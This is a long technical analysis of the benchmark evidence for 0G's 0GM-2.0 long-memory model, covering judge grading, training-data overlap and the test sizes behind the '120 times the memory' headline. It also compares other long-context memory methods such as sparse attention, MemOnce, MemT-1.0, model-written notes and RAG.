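For a customer with half a million tokens of text, the obvious alternative is to put all of it in a rival model's window. This wouldn't necessarily raise the rivals' scores, since models often overlook details in very long inputs. It would also take far more computation per question, although an operator can reduce this by keeping the documents' KV cache between questions. But if 0GM-2.0 beat Fable when Fable had the full text in its window, that would be much stronger evidence for the memory than beating Fable when it had only a handful of passages.

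The same collections are too small to test the advertised capacity. MuSiQue's has 1.41 million tokens, about 1.2% of 120 million, and TriviaQA's, the largest of the nine, has 10 million, about 8.3%. The score of 4.48 would then show that 0GM-2.0 can join facts from a memory that is almost empty. It may do nearly as well with a full memory, but it would have to find the same few passages in 85 times as much text.

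0G could run a larger test without writing new questions. The nine collections total about 24 million tokens. If the company replaced the ordinary MS MARCO collection with the 100-million-token one, the total would be about 117 million, or 97% of the limit for one account. It could load everything into one memory, ask the same questions and report how much each score fell. EverMind has had the benchmark data on its public page since March.

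Such a test would still leave out conversations, unlike the LoCoMo benchmark that 0G Foundation used for its earlier memory software.

### What could explain the gain over MSA

0GM-2.0 differs from the original MSA model in at least its size, training and memory design. Riley's article doesn't attribute the higher scores to any one of these differences, but readers could easily credit the new architecture for the entire improvement.

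EverMind used a 4-billion-parameter base model from 2025, and 0G used a much larger and presumably newer one. Size alone made only a moderate difference in EverMind's own tests. On MuSiQue, the best RAG system with a 235-billion-parameter model beat the best one with the small Qwen model by only 0.55 points, even though it had a better search model. 0GM-2.0's gain of 1.79 points is more than three times that difference.

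However, a better base model could matter more when it controls the search, because errors build up over repeated searches. If a question takes three steps and each step succeeds 75% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 42% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 86% of the time. These rates are close to the 42% and 87% that correspond to the reported scores, so a moderate improvement at each step could account for the whole jump without any change to the memory. The gain would be larger if 0GM-2.0 writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many recent models do and EverMind's base model does not.

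0G may have trained the model on more multi-hop questions, cleaner examples or longer contexts. EverMind's second stage of fine-tuning, which changed only the data and the context length, raised the MS MARCO score by almost a full point. It is therefore quite possible that training alone could raise the MuSiQue score by a similar amount.

The two changes that Riley describes, a memory that grows and a model that decides when to search it, should do little to raise scores on these benchmarks. The documents don't change during the test, and nearly every question requires a search, so a model that sometimes skips the search can rarely do better than one that always searches. If CMSA improved the scores, it probably did so through other changes that 0G hasn't described.

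*MSA × Qwen3.5*, the small re-implementation that may come from 0G, shows what such changes could look like. Its newer base model has 32 layers, 24 of which use linear attention. The re-implementation searches in the last 16 layers, 12 of which are linear. In those 12, it adds up the fixed-size summaries of the chosen documents, and the model starts reading the question from that total. The other four work much like EverMind's. Training leaves the base model's parameters fixed and adjusts only the router and some small added matrices. This design changes both how the model reads its memory and how much training it needs, so it could raise or lower the scores.

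MuSiQue also had more room for improvement than the other benchmarks. A model that starts at 2.69 can gain at most 2.31 points, and 0GM-2.0 gained more than three quarters of that. On TriviaQA, where EverMind's model had scored 4.621, a perfect model could have gained only 0.38. Whatever caused the largest gain, it is unsurprising that it came on the hardest test.

To separate the causes, 0G could change one thing at a time. It could first train its 35-billion-parameter base with the unmodified MSA method and EverMind's mixture of data, then switch to its own data, and then add the CMSA changes. Each full run would take roughly 6,400 GPU-hours, by the earlier estimate for a model with 3 billion active parameters, which a company of 0G's size could afford.

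### Two different scores for the same baseline

The original MSA scored 2.69 on MuSiQue in 0G's tests but 2.211 in EverMind's paper. The model card for the released version also lists 2.211, so a better released model doesn't explain the gap. The paper's table doesn't contain 2.69, so 0G didn't copy the wrong number from it. The closest MuSiQue score in the paper is 2.647, for the large Qwen model with RAG.

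Differences in grading could explain it. In instructions that Chen and colleagues print in full, EverMind tells the judge to give a wrong answer 1 point if it stays on the topic and "does not contradict the core claim of the real answer", and 0 if it is gibberish, completely unrelated or "a pure hallucination". But the most common kind of wrong answer fits neither description. If the right answer is Rome and the model answers Paris, the answer contradicts the core claim but is not completely unrelated, so one judge may give it 1 point and another 0.

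On a hard benchmark, this makes a large difference. A model that gets 42% of the questions right averages 2.69 if every wrong answer scores 1, but 2.11 if every wrong answer scores 0. EverMind's 2.211 is between the two, close to the lower figure. EverMind's judge must have given many zeros, since one of the RAG systems averaged only 0.936 on MuSiQue, which is impossible if every answer gets at least 1 point. A more lenient judge at 0G could therefore account for the entire gap, although nothing published confirms this.

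If this is the reason, 0G's scores aren't directly comparable with those in EverMind's tables, but 0GM-2.0's improvement isn't exaggerated. With 0 points for each wrong answer, the two models would score about 2.11 and 4.35, a gain of 2.24 points instead of 1.79.

The gap may also exist because 0G used a version of MSA it had trained itself, perhaps on a newer base model, or asked only some of the questions. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.17 points with 1,000 questions in each test, but with 100 in each, a difference of half a point would be only mildly surprising. Since EverMind's model and test data are public, an outsider could rerun the baseline with several judges and see which ones give a score of 2.69.

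### How far to trust the judge

An LLM judge is useful because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. An exact-match program would reject "he worked for newspapers" as an answer to the question about John Mayne. The judge can accept it, but its decisions depend on which model is used and how its instructions are worded. Neither EverMind's paper nor Riley's article names the grading model.

Random mistakes by the judge would make a good system and a bad one look more alike, not create a false lead. If the judge reversed its verdict on 5% of answers at random, the difference between 87% and 42% correct would shrink from 45 percentage points to about 40. Mistakes that consistently favour one side are more serious, and the instructions allow at least one of them.

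Under EverMind's rules, a general-purpose model can lose a point for adding a sentence of explanation to a correct answer. If a rival answers 90% of the questions correctly and the judge deducts a point from half of those answers, the rival's average falls by 0.45, which could turn a win into a loss on an easy benchmark. 0G could have avoided this by instructing every model to answer in as few words as possible, but it isn't known whether it did.

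This penalty can't explain the jump on MuSiQue, because both MSA and 0GM-2.0 presumably learned to give short answers. It matters more for the comparisons with Opus, Fable and Astra, where the margins are unknown.

The judge also receives only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, not the documents, so it can't distinguish an answer the model found in its memory from one it had already learned in training. It has to treat the reference as correct even when it is out of date. Natural Questions dates from 2019, and some answers to questions about current champions or office-holders will have changed since. A rival model that gave the newer answer from its training would lose points.

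0G could check the judge's grades with little work. It could have people grade a few hundred answers and report how often they agree with the judge. It could also regrade everything with a judge from another developer, in case the first one gives higher scores to answers in the style of its own model family. Most reference answers are only a few words long, so a plain text match would also serve as a rough second measure. If 0GM-2.0 still led under all of these checks, the choice of judge would matter little. Publishing the answers would let others run these checks too.

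### Practice on related questions

The nine datasets appeared between 2016 and 2023, going by the references in Chen and colleagues. Any model trained since then, including both 0GM-2.0 and its rivals, may have seen some of the questions together with their answers.

Memorising test questions is the most extreme case, but a developer can also train a model on the official practice questions that come with a dataset. This is allowed, and it teaches the model what kinds of question to expect and how long the answers should be. On MuSiQue, it could also teach the model how the creators typically linked simple questions together. The model gains a real skill, but part of it is specific to MuSiQue, and a user's questions about old conversations won't follow the same patterns.

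EverMind's training included practice questions from at least three of its test datasets. The overlap could be larger, because the paper doesn't list the contents of its biggest data source, a collection of 5.8 million queries. Chen and colleagues also mention splitting the search chains "in the multi-hop datasets" into training examples, but don't say which datasets.

This practice affected EverMind's scores unevenly. Its training data contained about 499,000 queries from MS MARCO, 100,000 from Natural Questions and 73,000 from TriviaQA. The 4-billion-parameter model beat the larger RAG systems by more than a point on MS MARCO but lost to them on the other two. Practice on related questions evidently doesn't guarantee a win, although the one large win came on the dataset with the most practice queries.

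0G hasn't published the training data for 0GM-2.0, so we don't know whether the model was trained on the benchmarks. If it was trained on MuSiQue and the other models weren't, some of its lead there comes from that training. On TriviaQA, the other models could have the advantage, because they may have learned the answers from web pages in their training data.

A tester could avoid both problems by changing the facts in the documents. John Mayne could become a carpenter, every other person and place could consistently get a new name or attribute, and the reference answers could be updated to match. A model that looks things up in its memory would then answer "carpenter", while one that relies on its training would still answer "journalist".

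## Other ways to give a model a long memory

0GM-2.0 and the MSA method behind it keep compressed vectors outside the context window and search them. Some other developers keep every key and value but reduce the computation needed to attend to them. Others compress the whole history into a fixed-size memory, or save plain text that a model organises. Nearly all published tests of these other methods stop at 1 or 2 million tokens.

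### Sparse attention over a full cache

DeepSeek Sparse Attention, used in DeepSeek's large models, keeps the full cache and selects individual tokens from it. A small "lightning indexer" quickly scores every earlier token, and the model attends to those with the highest scores (Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Recursive Sparse Attention*, 2026). The model makes a new selection for every token it writes. In principle, once it has worked out that Anna's brother is called Tom, it can look for Tom at the next token, while MSA has to start another search.

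The Chinese developer MiniMax selects blocks of 128 tokens instead. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that scores every earlier token and gives each block the score of its best token. The model then attends to 16 blocks, or at most 2,048 tokens, always including the most recent block. One relevant token is enough to get a block selected, whereas MSA averages the routing keys of 64 tokens and can miss that token. In a 109-billion-parameter model, the method did about as well on benchmarks as full attention. At 1 million tokens, it processed the input 14.2 times as fast as full attention and generated output 7.6 times as fast.

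The attention computation itself fell by a factor of 28.4, and the formulas show why it can't fall much further:

Full attention: 2HdN²

MiniMax Sparse Attention: H_kv d_idx N² + 4HdN × 2,048

N is the number of tokens, H the number of query heads and d the length of their vectors. H_kv is the number of key-value heads, and d_idx is the length of the index's vectors. The first term of the second formula is the work of the index, which still compares every token with all earlier ones. If 16 query heads share each key-value head and all vectors have the same length, dividing the second formula by the first gives

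1/32 + 4,096/N

For N = 1,048,576, this is 0.0352, or 28.4 times less computation than full attention. That matches the published figure, so these are probably the real settings. With these settings, the index accounts for almost 90% of the remaining computation, and the saving can never exceed a factor of 32. Going from 1 million tokens to 120 million would still multiply the computation by about 12,800, compared with 14,400 for full attention.

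Neither method shrinks the cache. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* describes a way to keep most of it off the GPU. A separate indexer predicts which parts of the history the model will soon need, and only those parts stay in GPU memory. On average, they took up 13.5% as much space as the full cache, and accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. At 500,000 tokens, the method reduced the cache's GPU memory use by over 90%. The indexer takes little compute to train because its developers could train it like an ordinary search model, without loading the large model.

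### Searching the cache as a tree

Recursive Sparse Attention (RecSA) avoids scoring every token. Wang and colleagues group each 16 consecutive tokens under a node, then each 16 nodes under a higher node, and so on. Every node has a key and a value that summarise everything below it. For a text of a million tokens, the search goes as follows:

1. The tree has 62,500 nodes directly above the tokens and 3,907 nodes above those. The model scores all 3,907.
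2. It opens the best 256, which gives it 4,096 nodes on the level below.
3. It opens the best 256 of those and gets 4,096 individual tokens.
4. It attends to these tokens in full, and to the summaries of the nodes it left closed.

The model therefore scores about 8,000 nodes instead of a million tokens. Each additional level lets the tree cover 16 times as much text, so 120 million tokens would need only two more levels, five in total. RecSA also numbers positions within each list of candidates, which keeps every distance below 4,096. Like MSA, it can therefore run on texts far longer than the ones it was trained on, which had about 32,000 tokens.

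Wang and colleagues built RecSA into Qwen3-4B and tested it on RULER, the set of long-context tests that EverMind also used. The table gives RecSA's average over 13 tasks, the best average of any rival method in their main comparison, and RecSA's scores on three of the tasks. "Look-alikes" is the hardest needle test. Its haystack consists entirely of other needles, and both the names and the answers are long random strings.

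| Tokens | RecSA, average | Best rival, average | Easiest needle test | Look-alikes | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 100 | 96.4 | 64.3 |
| 131,000 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 100 | 37.5 | 46.4 |
| 262,000 | 75.9 | 68.4 | 100 | 12.5 | 33.9 |
| 524,000 | 69.7 | 58.0 | 100 | 0 | 30.0 |
| 1 million | 60.5 | 40.0 | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 million | 49.3 | 34.0 | 100 | 0 | 25.0 |

RecSA's average combines very different scores. At 2 million tokens, it found the easiest needle every time but failed all 16 look-alike questions. Its score of 6.2 on those questions at 1 million tokens represents one correct answer out of 16, and no rival got any right at 524,000 tokens or more. The HotpotQA scores at the longest lengths also rest on 16 questions each, so the apparent recovery at 2 million may be luck. Gollapudi and colleagues found the same weakness in EverMind's model when they filled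 its memory with near-duplicates. A larger model trained on million-token texts would surely do better, but a model can have a high average on needle tests and still fail almost every question about similar passages.

With 2 million tokens in the cache, RecSA took 10.7 milliseconds to write a token on one H200 chip, compared with 2.9 seconds for full attention. Reading the 2 million tokens in the first place took ten minutes instead of an hour. But the cache took up 275 GiB, so most of it had to go into the host computer's ordinary memory. At 120 million tokens, a cache of this kind would need the 17.7 TB calculated earlier. The search would still be fast, but few operators could afford to store that much for each customer.

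Researchers have tested very small models on longer texts. Wang and colleagues mention HSA, a sparse-attention method. Its developers trained models of about 240 million parameters on texts of 4,000 tokens, fine-tuned them on RULER tasks and tested them on texts of up to 32 million tokens. The context windows of 10 million tokens or more that companies have announced, such as Magic's and Llama 4 Scout's, are either unavailable or unreliable long before they are full.

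### A compressed bank that is searched once

The closest published relative of MSA is MemOnce, which Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026) presented on 1 December, two days before 0G released its model. Both have a memory bank that grows with the history, but MSA saves averaged keys and values from half of the model's layers, while MemOnce saves only the last layer's hidden states for the last eighth of each segment of text. Those final tokens have already attended to the rest of the segment, so their hidden states can carry its meaning. When the model uses a memory, small trained networks turn the saved states into keys and values for every attention layer.

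This makes the bank smaller. With hidden states of 2,560 numbers, a typical width for a 4-billion-parameter model, the bank needs 2,560 × 2 / 8 = 640 bytes per token of history, or 77 GB for 120 million tokens, compared with 207 GB in EverMind's format. The search is also simpler, because MemOnce makes one selection per input and uses it in all layers. A full bank would have 15 million saved states, so one search would take at most 15 million comparisons. MSA would need about 13.5 billion for a 50-token question, because it compares every question token with every chunk in each head and layer.

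Nie and colleagues adapted Qwen3.5-4B in this way and tested it on five memory benchmarks with histories of 4,000 to 1 million tokens. It scored 5.77% higher overall than the same model with the full history in its context window. They say it is the first model with a built-in memory to beat its full-context version. At 1 million tokens, it also processed the input 6.9 times as fast, and its cache was 1,313 times smaller. The cache figure includes only the memories active on the GPU for one input. The rest of the bank is stored in ordinary memory or on a disk and keeps growing.

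The single search is also MemOnce's likely weak point. MemOnce keeps the same selection while it writes the answer, so if the message about Tom's job doesn't resemble the question about Anna's brother, the model can't retrieve it later. MSA's Memory Interleave loop is meant for such cases, and an agent built on MemOnce would have to imitate it by sending the model a second input. A detail at the start of a segment may also leave little trace in the final eighth. Unlike MSA, MemOnce doesn't retrieve the original text, which EverMind's model needed to answer well.

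### A memory that never grows

MemTensor's MemT-1.0 models write the history into a store of fixed size. The model updates this store after each turn of a conversation and then no longer needs the text. With 256,000 tokens of history, the store takes up about 40 MiB, compared with 5.06 GiB for a full cache, according to 杨 (2026), in *记忆张量MemT 1.0发布并开源，长历史推理提速最高近4倍*. The store is about 130 times smaller at that length, and the ratio grows with the history because only the cache gets bigger.

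The store consists of matrices, and the model updates them with a mechanism that 杨 calls GDN-2. It is presumably a later version of GDN, a form of linear attention. Nie and colleagues give GDN's rule for updating a matrix S with a new key k and value v:

S_new = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

The model reads from the matrix by multiplying it with a key, so Sk in the formula is what the memory currently returns for k, and v − αSk is the correction needed to make it return v instead. The model computes the two gates, α and β, from the text. A low α makes the whole memory fade, and a low β means the new information hardly changes it.

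Suppose both gates are 1 and the key for Tom's city is (1, 0). The value for Leeds is (1, 0), and the value for York is (0, 1). The table shows what the memory returns after each message.

| Message | Key | Value to store | What the memory then returns for Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom works in Leeds | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0), Leeds |
| Tom has moved to York | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1), York |
| Sam works in Leeds | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.64), a mixture of both |

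The method's strength is that a new fact replaces the old one, as in the second line, whereas MSA would keep both. But facts with partly overlapping keys interfere with each other, so storing a fact about Sam in the third line damages the one about Tom. A matrix with 128 rows and columns can hold at most 128 facts without such interference, and only if their keys are all at right angles to each other.

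MemTensor trained the model to select what to keep. In the first stage, on 20 billion tokens, the model learned to predict later text from its memory of earlier text. In the second, on 14 billion tokens, it learned to answer questions from its memory, with a stronger model as teacher. ifanr's *押注记忆原生，MemT 1.0 破局养成系 AI 下半场* (2026) reports that the smallest model, Nano, averaged 47.0 on 11 memory benchmarks with the second stage and 36.3 without it. The models also divide the store among several "memory experts", much as a mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters. Increasing the number of experts from two to four raised scores by as much as 2.7 points.

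One of MemTensor's examples resembles the case of Tom's move. A user gave the time of an exhibition, then moved it to Sunday, and also mentioned a Monday alternative that nobody adopted. More than 500 turns and about 66,000 tokens of unrelated talk followed. Without the original text, the model gave both the old and the new time and distinguished the Sunday decision from the Monday idea. This is only one example, and the company chose it, but a similarity search often gets this kind of question wrong.

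The benchmark averages are lower than this example might suggest. The middle model, Flash, scored 50.6, roughly level with text retrieval and 12.5 points above the best earlier method that keeps its memory inside the model. Faisal (2026) reports in *MemTensor and Nvidia Open-Source MemT-1.0-Pro, a 554B Model That Remembers* that the largest model, Pro, averaged 53.08. MemTensor concedes that some systems that search text still do better on very long histories when the task needs a lot of detailed evidence.

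One would expect this from the size of the store. At four bytes per token, 256,000 tokens of text take up about 1 MB, so the 40 MiB store is 40 times as large as the text. The two would be equal at roughly 10 million tokens. At 120 million, the text would be 11 times as large as the store, and the model would have to have forgotten most of the wording. 杨 gives the size of Pro's memory only as 13M, which more likely refers to 13 million numbers than to tokens. At two bytes each, these numbers would take up 26 MB. Faisal calls the memory a "13-million-token dynamic memory state", but the figure is probably not a capacity that can be compared with 0G's 120 million.

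Reading from a fixed store is fast. The first word of an answer came after 104 to 112 milliseconds however long the history was, while a model with the full cache took 445 milliseconds at 256,000 tokens. The store can also hold lessons from earlier work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Nano solved 66.07% without lessons and 69.73% when the system wrote a relevant one into its memory each time it got stuck. Putting the same kind of lesson into the context as text gave 69.13%. The two methods are practically equal, which is a good result for a memory the model can't reread.

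Operators can save the store as a file and reload it later without the conversation. But they can't look up a fact in the file, because each fact is spread over many numbers that also encode other facts. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, calls memory inside a model "often less transparent and harder to edit safely" than memory outside it.

### Memory kept as text

Most agents keep their memories as text. Tencent divides such a system into three parts: a writer that turns the conversation into notes, a retriever that finds notes for a new question, and a reader that answers from them. The writer's step is the hardest because it must select what to keep before anyone has asked the question. Even a capable reader can't recover a fact that the writer left out. Saving everything costs more and makes the right note harder to find.

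Commercial systems usually give the writing to a general-purpose model with a long prompt. Tencent instead trained a specialist, Hy-Memory-30B-A3B. Its training conversations consist of chunks of about ten turns. After the model has written notes on several chunks, a second model answers questions from the notes alone, and a third grades the answers. Each chunk then gets a score:

score = R + 2O − 0.3P

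R is the average grade on questions about that chunk. These include traps, which check that the model did not save things like polite encouragement. O measures how much the chunk's notes contributed to answers that combine several chunks. P is a penalty for notes that grow too fast. It rises steeply from 0 to 1:

P = (e³ˣ − 1) / (e³ − 1)

Here x is 0 up to a permitted rate of growth and 1 at a maximum rate. Halfway between them, P is 0.18, so a chunk with R = 0.8 and O = 0.5 would score 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.05 = 1.75. The penalty is therefore small for a little extra text but still discourages the model from copying everything. Other training questions check whether the notes record both a new fact and the one it replaced, for example that Tom moved from Leeds to York.

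Tencent tried the writer in four memory systems, keeping the retriever, reader and judge the same. It averaged 55.49%, compared with 54.62% for Claude Opus 5 and 47.66% for the model Tencent started from. In two of the four systems, it led Opus by 0.02 points or less, which Tencent regards as a tie. Its clearest lead, 2.86 points, came in a system not used in training. So a model with about 3 billion active parameters can write notes about as well as a much larger one. The best and worst writers were 11 points apart, even though nothing else in the systems changed.

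Notes also add ongoing work for the agent, which must read them. *Memory Tax* (2026) compares agents that save lessons from earlier tasks with agents that have no memory and agents that use plain RAG. The table gives some of its results on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

| Memory | Household tasks: success | Tokens per task | Shopping: score | Tokens per task |
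|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 75,900 | 45.9 | 9,400 |
| Plain RAG | 73.1% | 234,800 | 38.4 | 36,800 |
| Memp | 76.1% | 237,700 | 44.5 | 37,600 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.7% | 254,000 | 34.3 | 40,100 |
| SkillPro | 47.0% | 1,226,300 | 42.5 | 297,700 |

Memory helped most agents on the household tasks but none on the shopping tasks. SkillPro did worse on the household tasks than an agent without memory, despite using 16 times as many tokens. Only Memp beat plain RAG on both tests while using about as many tokens as it did. These memories cover how to do a task, not what a user said, but the results show that an irrelevant memory can do harm, which is a good argument for a model that decides when to search.

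Personal assistants such as Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and xAI's Grok Bot have made long memory more important. In an article promoting MemT, ifanr complains that the usual add-on retrieval is at best like leafing through old notes, and that assistants repeat mistakes their users have already corrected. Well-organised text has done better in tests than this criticism implies.

### Tests with a million tokens of conversation

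BEAM is a benchmark that tests ten abilities in long conversations, including ordering events, following earlier instructions and noticing that a fact has changed. Its versions include histories of about 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million tokens. *HEAMS* (2026) gives results for questions about changed facts. HippoRAG, Letta and MilaMem are external memory systems. HippoRAG links facts in a graph before it searches them, and Letta lets an agent manage its own notes.

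| History | All text in the context | Letta | HippoRAG | MilaMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| 500,000 tokens | 15.7% | 34.3% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| 1 million tokens | 2.9% | 42.9% | 64.3% | 61.4% |

With the text in its context, the model answered only 2 of 70 questions correctly at 1 million tokens, while HippoRAG answered 45. On multi-hop questions about the much shorter LoCoMo conversations, the model with the text in its context scored 94.7% and HippoRAG scored 93.6%. A memory system therefore seems to become worthwhile somewhere between these lengths.

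*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) reports the opposite result on EverMemBench, whose histories also have about 1 million tokens. Gemini 3 Flash scored 13 to 20 points higher with the whole history in its context than with any of the published memory systems. BRIDGE, the deliberately simple memory system the paper proposes, beat the best published system by 6.3 points but was still 7.1 points behind the full context. The choice of model probably explains much of the disagreement. A memory that shows a model only parts of the history helps a lot if the model handles long texts poorly or can't fit them in its window, but helps little if it handles a million tokens well. No current model could fit 120 million tokens in its context, so a comparison at that length could only be between memory systems.

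Overall scores on the 1-million-token version of BEAM vary widely. MemT-1.0-Pro scored 41.80 and the smaller Flash 37.04, both without access to the text. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports that SOMEM, a system in which an agent organises its own notes, passed 69.29% of the questions with GPT-6.1 Sol as the reader and the older GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With GPT-6 Sol as the judge, the pass rate was 84.14%. Changing the judge added about 15 points, which is more than the lead of most memory systems over their rivals. The gap between SOMEM and MemT also reflects a different reading model and possibly a different scoring method, so it is weak evidence on whether text or a fixed store is the better memory.

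0G could run the same test with little effort, since one of these histories would fill less than 1% of an account's 120 million tokens. The results would show how well 0GM-2.0 handles changed facts and the order of events, which none of its four named benchmarks was designed to measure.

### How the approaches compare

The storage figures below are estimates for 120 million tokens of history. The figures for the full cache and the compressed banks assume a model of about 4 billion parameters.

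| Approach | Capacity | Loss of detail | Cost per question | Deleting one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention over a full cache (DeepSeek, MiniMax, RecSA) | 17.7 TB; RecSA tested to 2 million tokens | None in storage, but the selection can miss relevant tokens | Grows with the history, though very slowly in RecSA | Hard, because the vectors of all later text may reflect it |
| Compressed bank (MSA, MemOnce) | 207 GB for MSA, 77 GB for MemOnce; tested to 100 million and 1 million tokens | Moderate; MSA rereads the original text to make up for it | The search grows with the history, the work of answering hardly does | Easy in MSA if the text goes too; in MemOnce, later entries may contain traces |
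| Fixed-size store (MemT-1.0) | About 40 MiB at any length; tested to 1 million tokens | High, and increases with the history | Constant | Hard, because the fact has no entry of its own; the safe way is to rebuild the store from the remaining text |
| Notes written by a model (Hy-Memory, SOMEM) | Usually less than the original text; tested to 1 million tokens | Whatever the writer left out is gone | A search, plus the tokens of the notes | Fairly easy, but the fact may appear in several notes |
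| Original text with a search system (RAG) | About 2.5 GB | None in storage, but the search can miss passages | One or more searches, plus the tokens of the passages | Easy: delete the passage and its vector |

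## What "120 times the memory" compares

The headline of Riley's article gives 0GM-2.0 "120 times the memory of leading AI models". The argument behind it is short:

1. Leading models accept 1 million tokens.
2. 0GM-2.0 can draw on 120 million.
3. Therefore, 0GM-2.0 has 120 times the memory.

The first statement is true of most leading models, although the ratio would be 240 for Grok 4.7 and 12 for Llama 4 Scout. The second gives the limit 0G sets on how much a customer may store in one account.

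The third statement doesn't follow, because a context window limits how much a model can read at once, while the account limit applies to how much the system can store for later. Riley's opening paragraphs are more careful than the headline, because they compare the 120 million tokens with the rivals' "context windows". The description of 0G's announcement gives the 120 million figure without a ratio.

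If one compares windows with windows, 0GM-2.0 comes out behind, with only about a quarter of what its main rivals offer.

Even for storage alone, the advantage depends on how much history there is to store. For a history of N tokens, and a rival that simply loses whatever no longer fits in its window, it is

min(N, 120 million) / min(N, 1 million)

The chat user assumed earlier, who adds 20,000 tokens a day, gets no advantage for the first 50 days because both systems can hold everything. After a year, 0GM-2.0 holds only 7.3 times as much as the other system. A coding agent fills its account far sooner, so the 120-times figure is more relevant to agents than to chat.

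### Stored, attended and used

To answer a question about the past, the system must have stored the relevant text, the search must bring that text to the model, and the model must use it correctly. The share of correct answers is roughly a product:

correct = stored × attended × used

Here "stored" is the share of questions whose evidence is in the memory, "attended" is the share of those for which all the evidence reaches the model, and "used" is the share of those that the model answers correctly. The formula ignores questions the model answers from its training or by luck. The 120 in the headline concerns only "stored".

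With EverMind's setting of 16 documents and an assumed 1,000 tokens per document, one search retrieves 16,000 tokens, or about 0.013% of a 120-million-token memory. The total for one answer can be several times higher, because different layers can choose different documents and the model can search again. 0G hasn't published the number or length of the documents 0GM-2.0 retrieves, so the model's own figure is unknown. Its context window limits it to 262,144 tokens of original text at once, or 0.22% of a full memory. A rival with a 1-million-token window can read almost four times as much at once.

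Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MINTEval*, measured the second and third factors separately. They built a benchmark from histories in which facts change many times, 86 updates on average, and tested retrieval systems and memory agents on it. On questions about the revision histories of Wikipedia articles, the store always contained the evidence, but it reached the model in only 58.3% of cases. Mistakes in answering cost another 25.2 percentage points:

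1 × 0.583 × 0.57 ≈ 0.33

A larger store would not have improved this result, because the first factor was already 1.

A model can also overlook text in its context window. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions that depended on two facts hidden in long texts, and told them to cite the lines they had relied on. Gemini 3 Flash cited each fact more than 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main fact 64.6% of the time and the second only 21.4%. The second fact was general knowledge, such as what a dish contains, so a model could sometimes do without it, but that is a weaker explanation for the low figure on the main fact.

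Sending more text to the model doesn't reliably help either. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of passages that a plain RAG system passed to GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The score was nearly the same with 5 to 60 passages, but fell by 14.6 points with 120 passages (about 31,000 tokens). Newer models would probably handle that amount better.

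### Four tasks over a long history

How much of the record a model needs depends on the question.

| Task | Example | What has to reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find one stated fact | What did the plumber charge? | One passage |
| Join two distant facts | Which city does Anna's brother work in? | Two passages, one of which may not resemble the question |
| Count every occurrence | How many times have I complained about my landlord? | Every relevant passage |
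| Give the latest value of a fact that changed many times | Where does Tom live now, after 20 moves? | The newest passage, and a sign that it is the newest |

Bao and colleagues compared selection with full reading on a benchmark that tests similar tasks separately. *MEME* (2026) defines exact recall as repeating one stored fact word for word. Aggregation combines several facts from separate sessions, and tracking reconstructs all the values a fact has had, in order. In a cascade, the user states a rule and later changes something it depends on. For example, a user might say that their gym is always the one nearest the office, and months later that the office has moved. The model has to work out that the gym has changed too.

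The RAG system in this comparison split the history into passages of 256 tokens, found the 128 closest to the question and used a reranker to select 15 of them, so the model read at most 3,840 tokens of the history. In a second condition, the model had the full history in its context window, and in a third it received only the relevant evidence, in chronological order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

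| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: RAG | Full history | Evidence only | GPT-4o-mini: RAG | Full history | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 93 | 98 |
| Cascade | 3.7 | 48.2 | 82.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Aggregation | 21 | 59 | 63 | 19 | 10 | 47 |
| Tracking | 87 | 88 | 92 | 78 | 44 | 81 |

A selective memory works best when the answer is a single stated fact. Fifteen short passages were enough for both models, and each did slightly better with them than with the full history. Near-duplicates can still disrupt the search, as they did for EverMind's model.

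**Joining two distant facts** is much harder for a single search. Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles, about 1.2 million tokens, for the two to four facts needed to answer each question. The top ten passages included at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all the facts for only 19%. This gap is about what we would expect if the search found each fact independently. An 82% chance of finding at least one fact would mean a 33% chance of finding both when a question needs two, and an 8% chance of finding all three when it needs three.

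With those ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly. It answered 86% correctly when it read a long text containing all the right articles plus 20 others. Banerjee and colleagues warn that these scores aren't directly comparable, because the long text was guaranteed to include the right articles, while the search had to find them in the whole collection. In a fairer test, both methods used the same 11 scientific papers. Full reading still scored higher with all five models, but by only 0.05 to 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test had only 38 questions.

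Fetching more passages can solve this, but the system may need a large share of the text. In a text of a million characters, Banerjee and colleagues had to retrieve the 920 best-matching lines, over a fifth of the text, before they had both of the facts a question needed. At the same share, a search of a full 120-million-token memory would have to return 26 million tokens, about 100 times what fits in 0GM-2.0's window. It makes far more sense to search again after reading the first fact, as MSA does with Memory Interleave. Selection therefore suits this task if the system can repeat the search and the first passage indicates what to search for next.

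Performance on the cascades also depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek solved 82% of them from the evidence alone, while GPT-4o-mini solved almost none. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the two likely base models of 0GM-2.0, solved 39.6%. Unless 0G's training improved on this, 0GM-2.0 would fail most such questions even with a perfect memory.

Counting needs the whole record. If a user's 40 complaints about a landlord are in 40 separate documents, a search that selects 16 documents misses at least 24 complaints. Repeated searches can find more but may still miss some. MEME's aggregation questions don't ask for a count, but an answer to them is also wrong if it leaves out one item. DeepSeek scored 59% on these questions with the full history and 21% with RAG.

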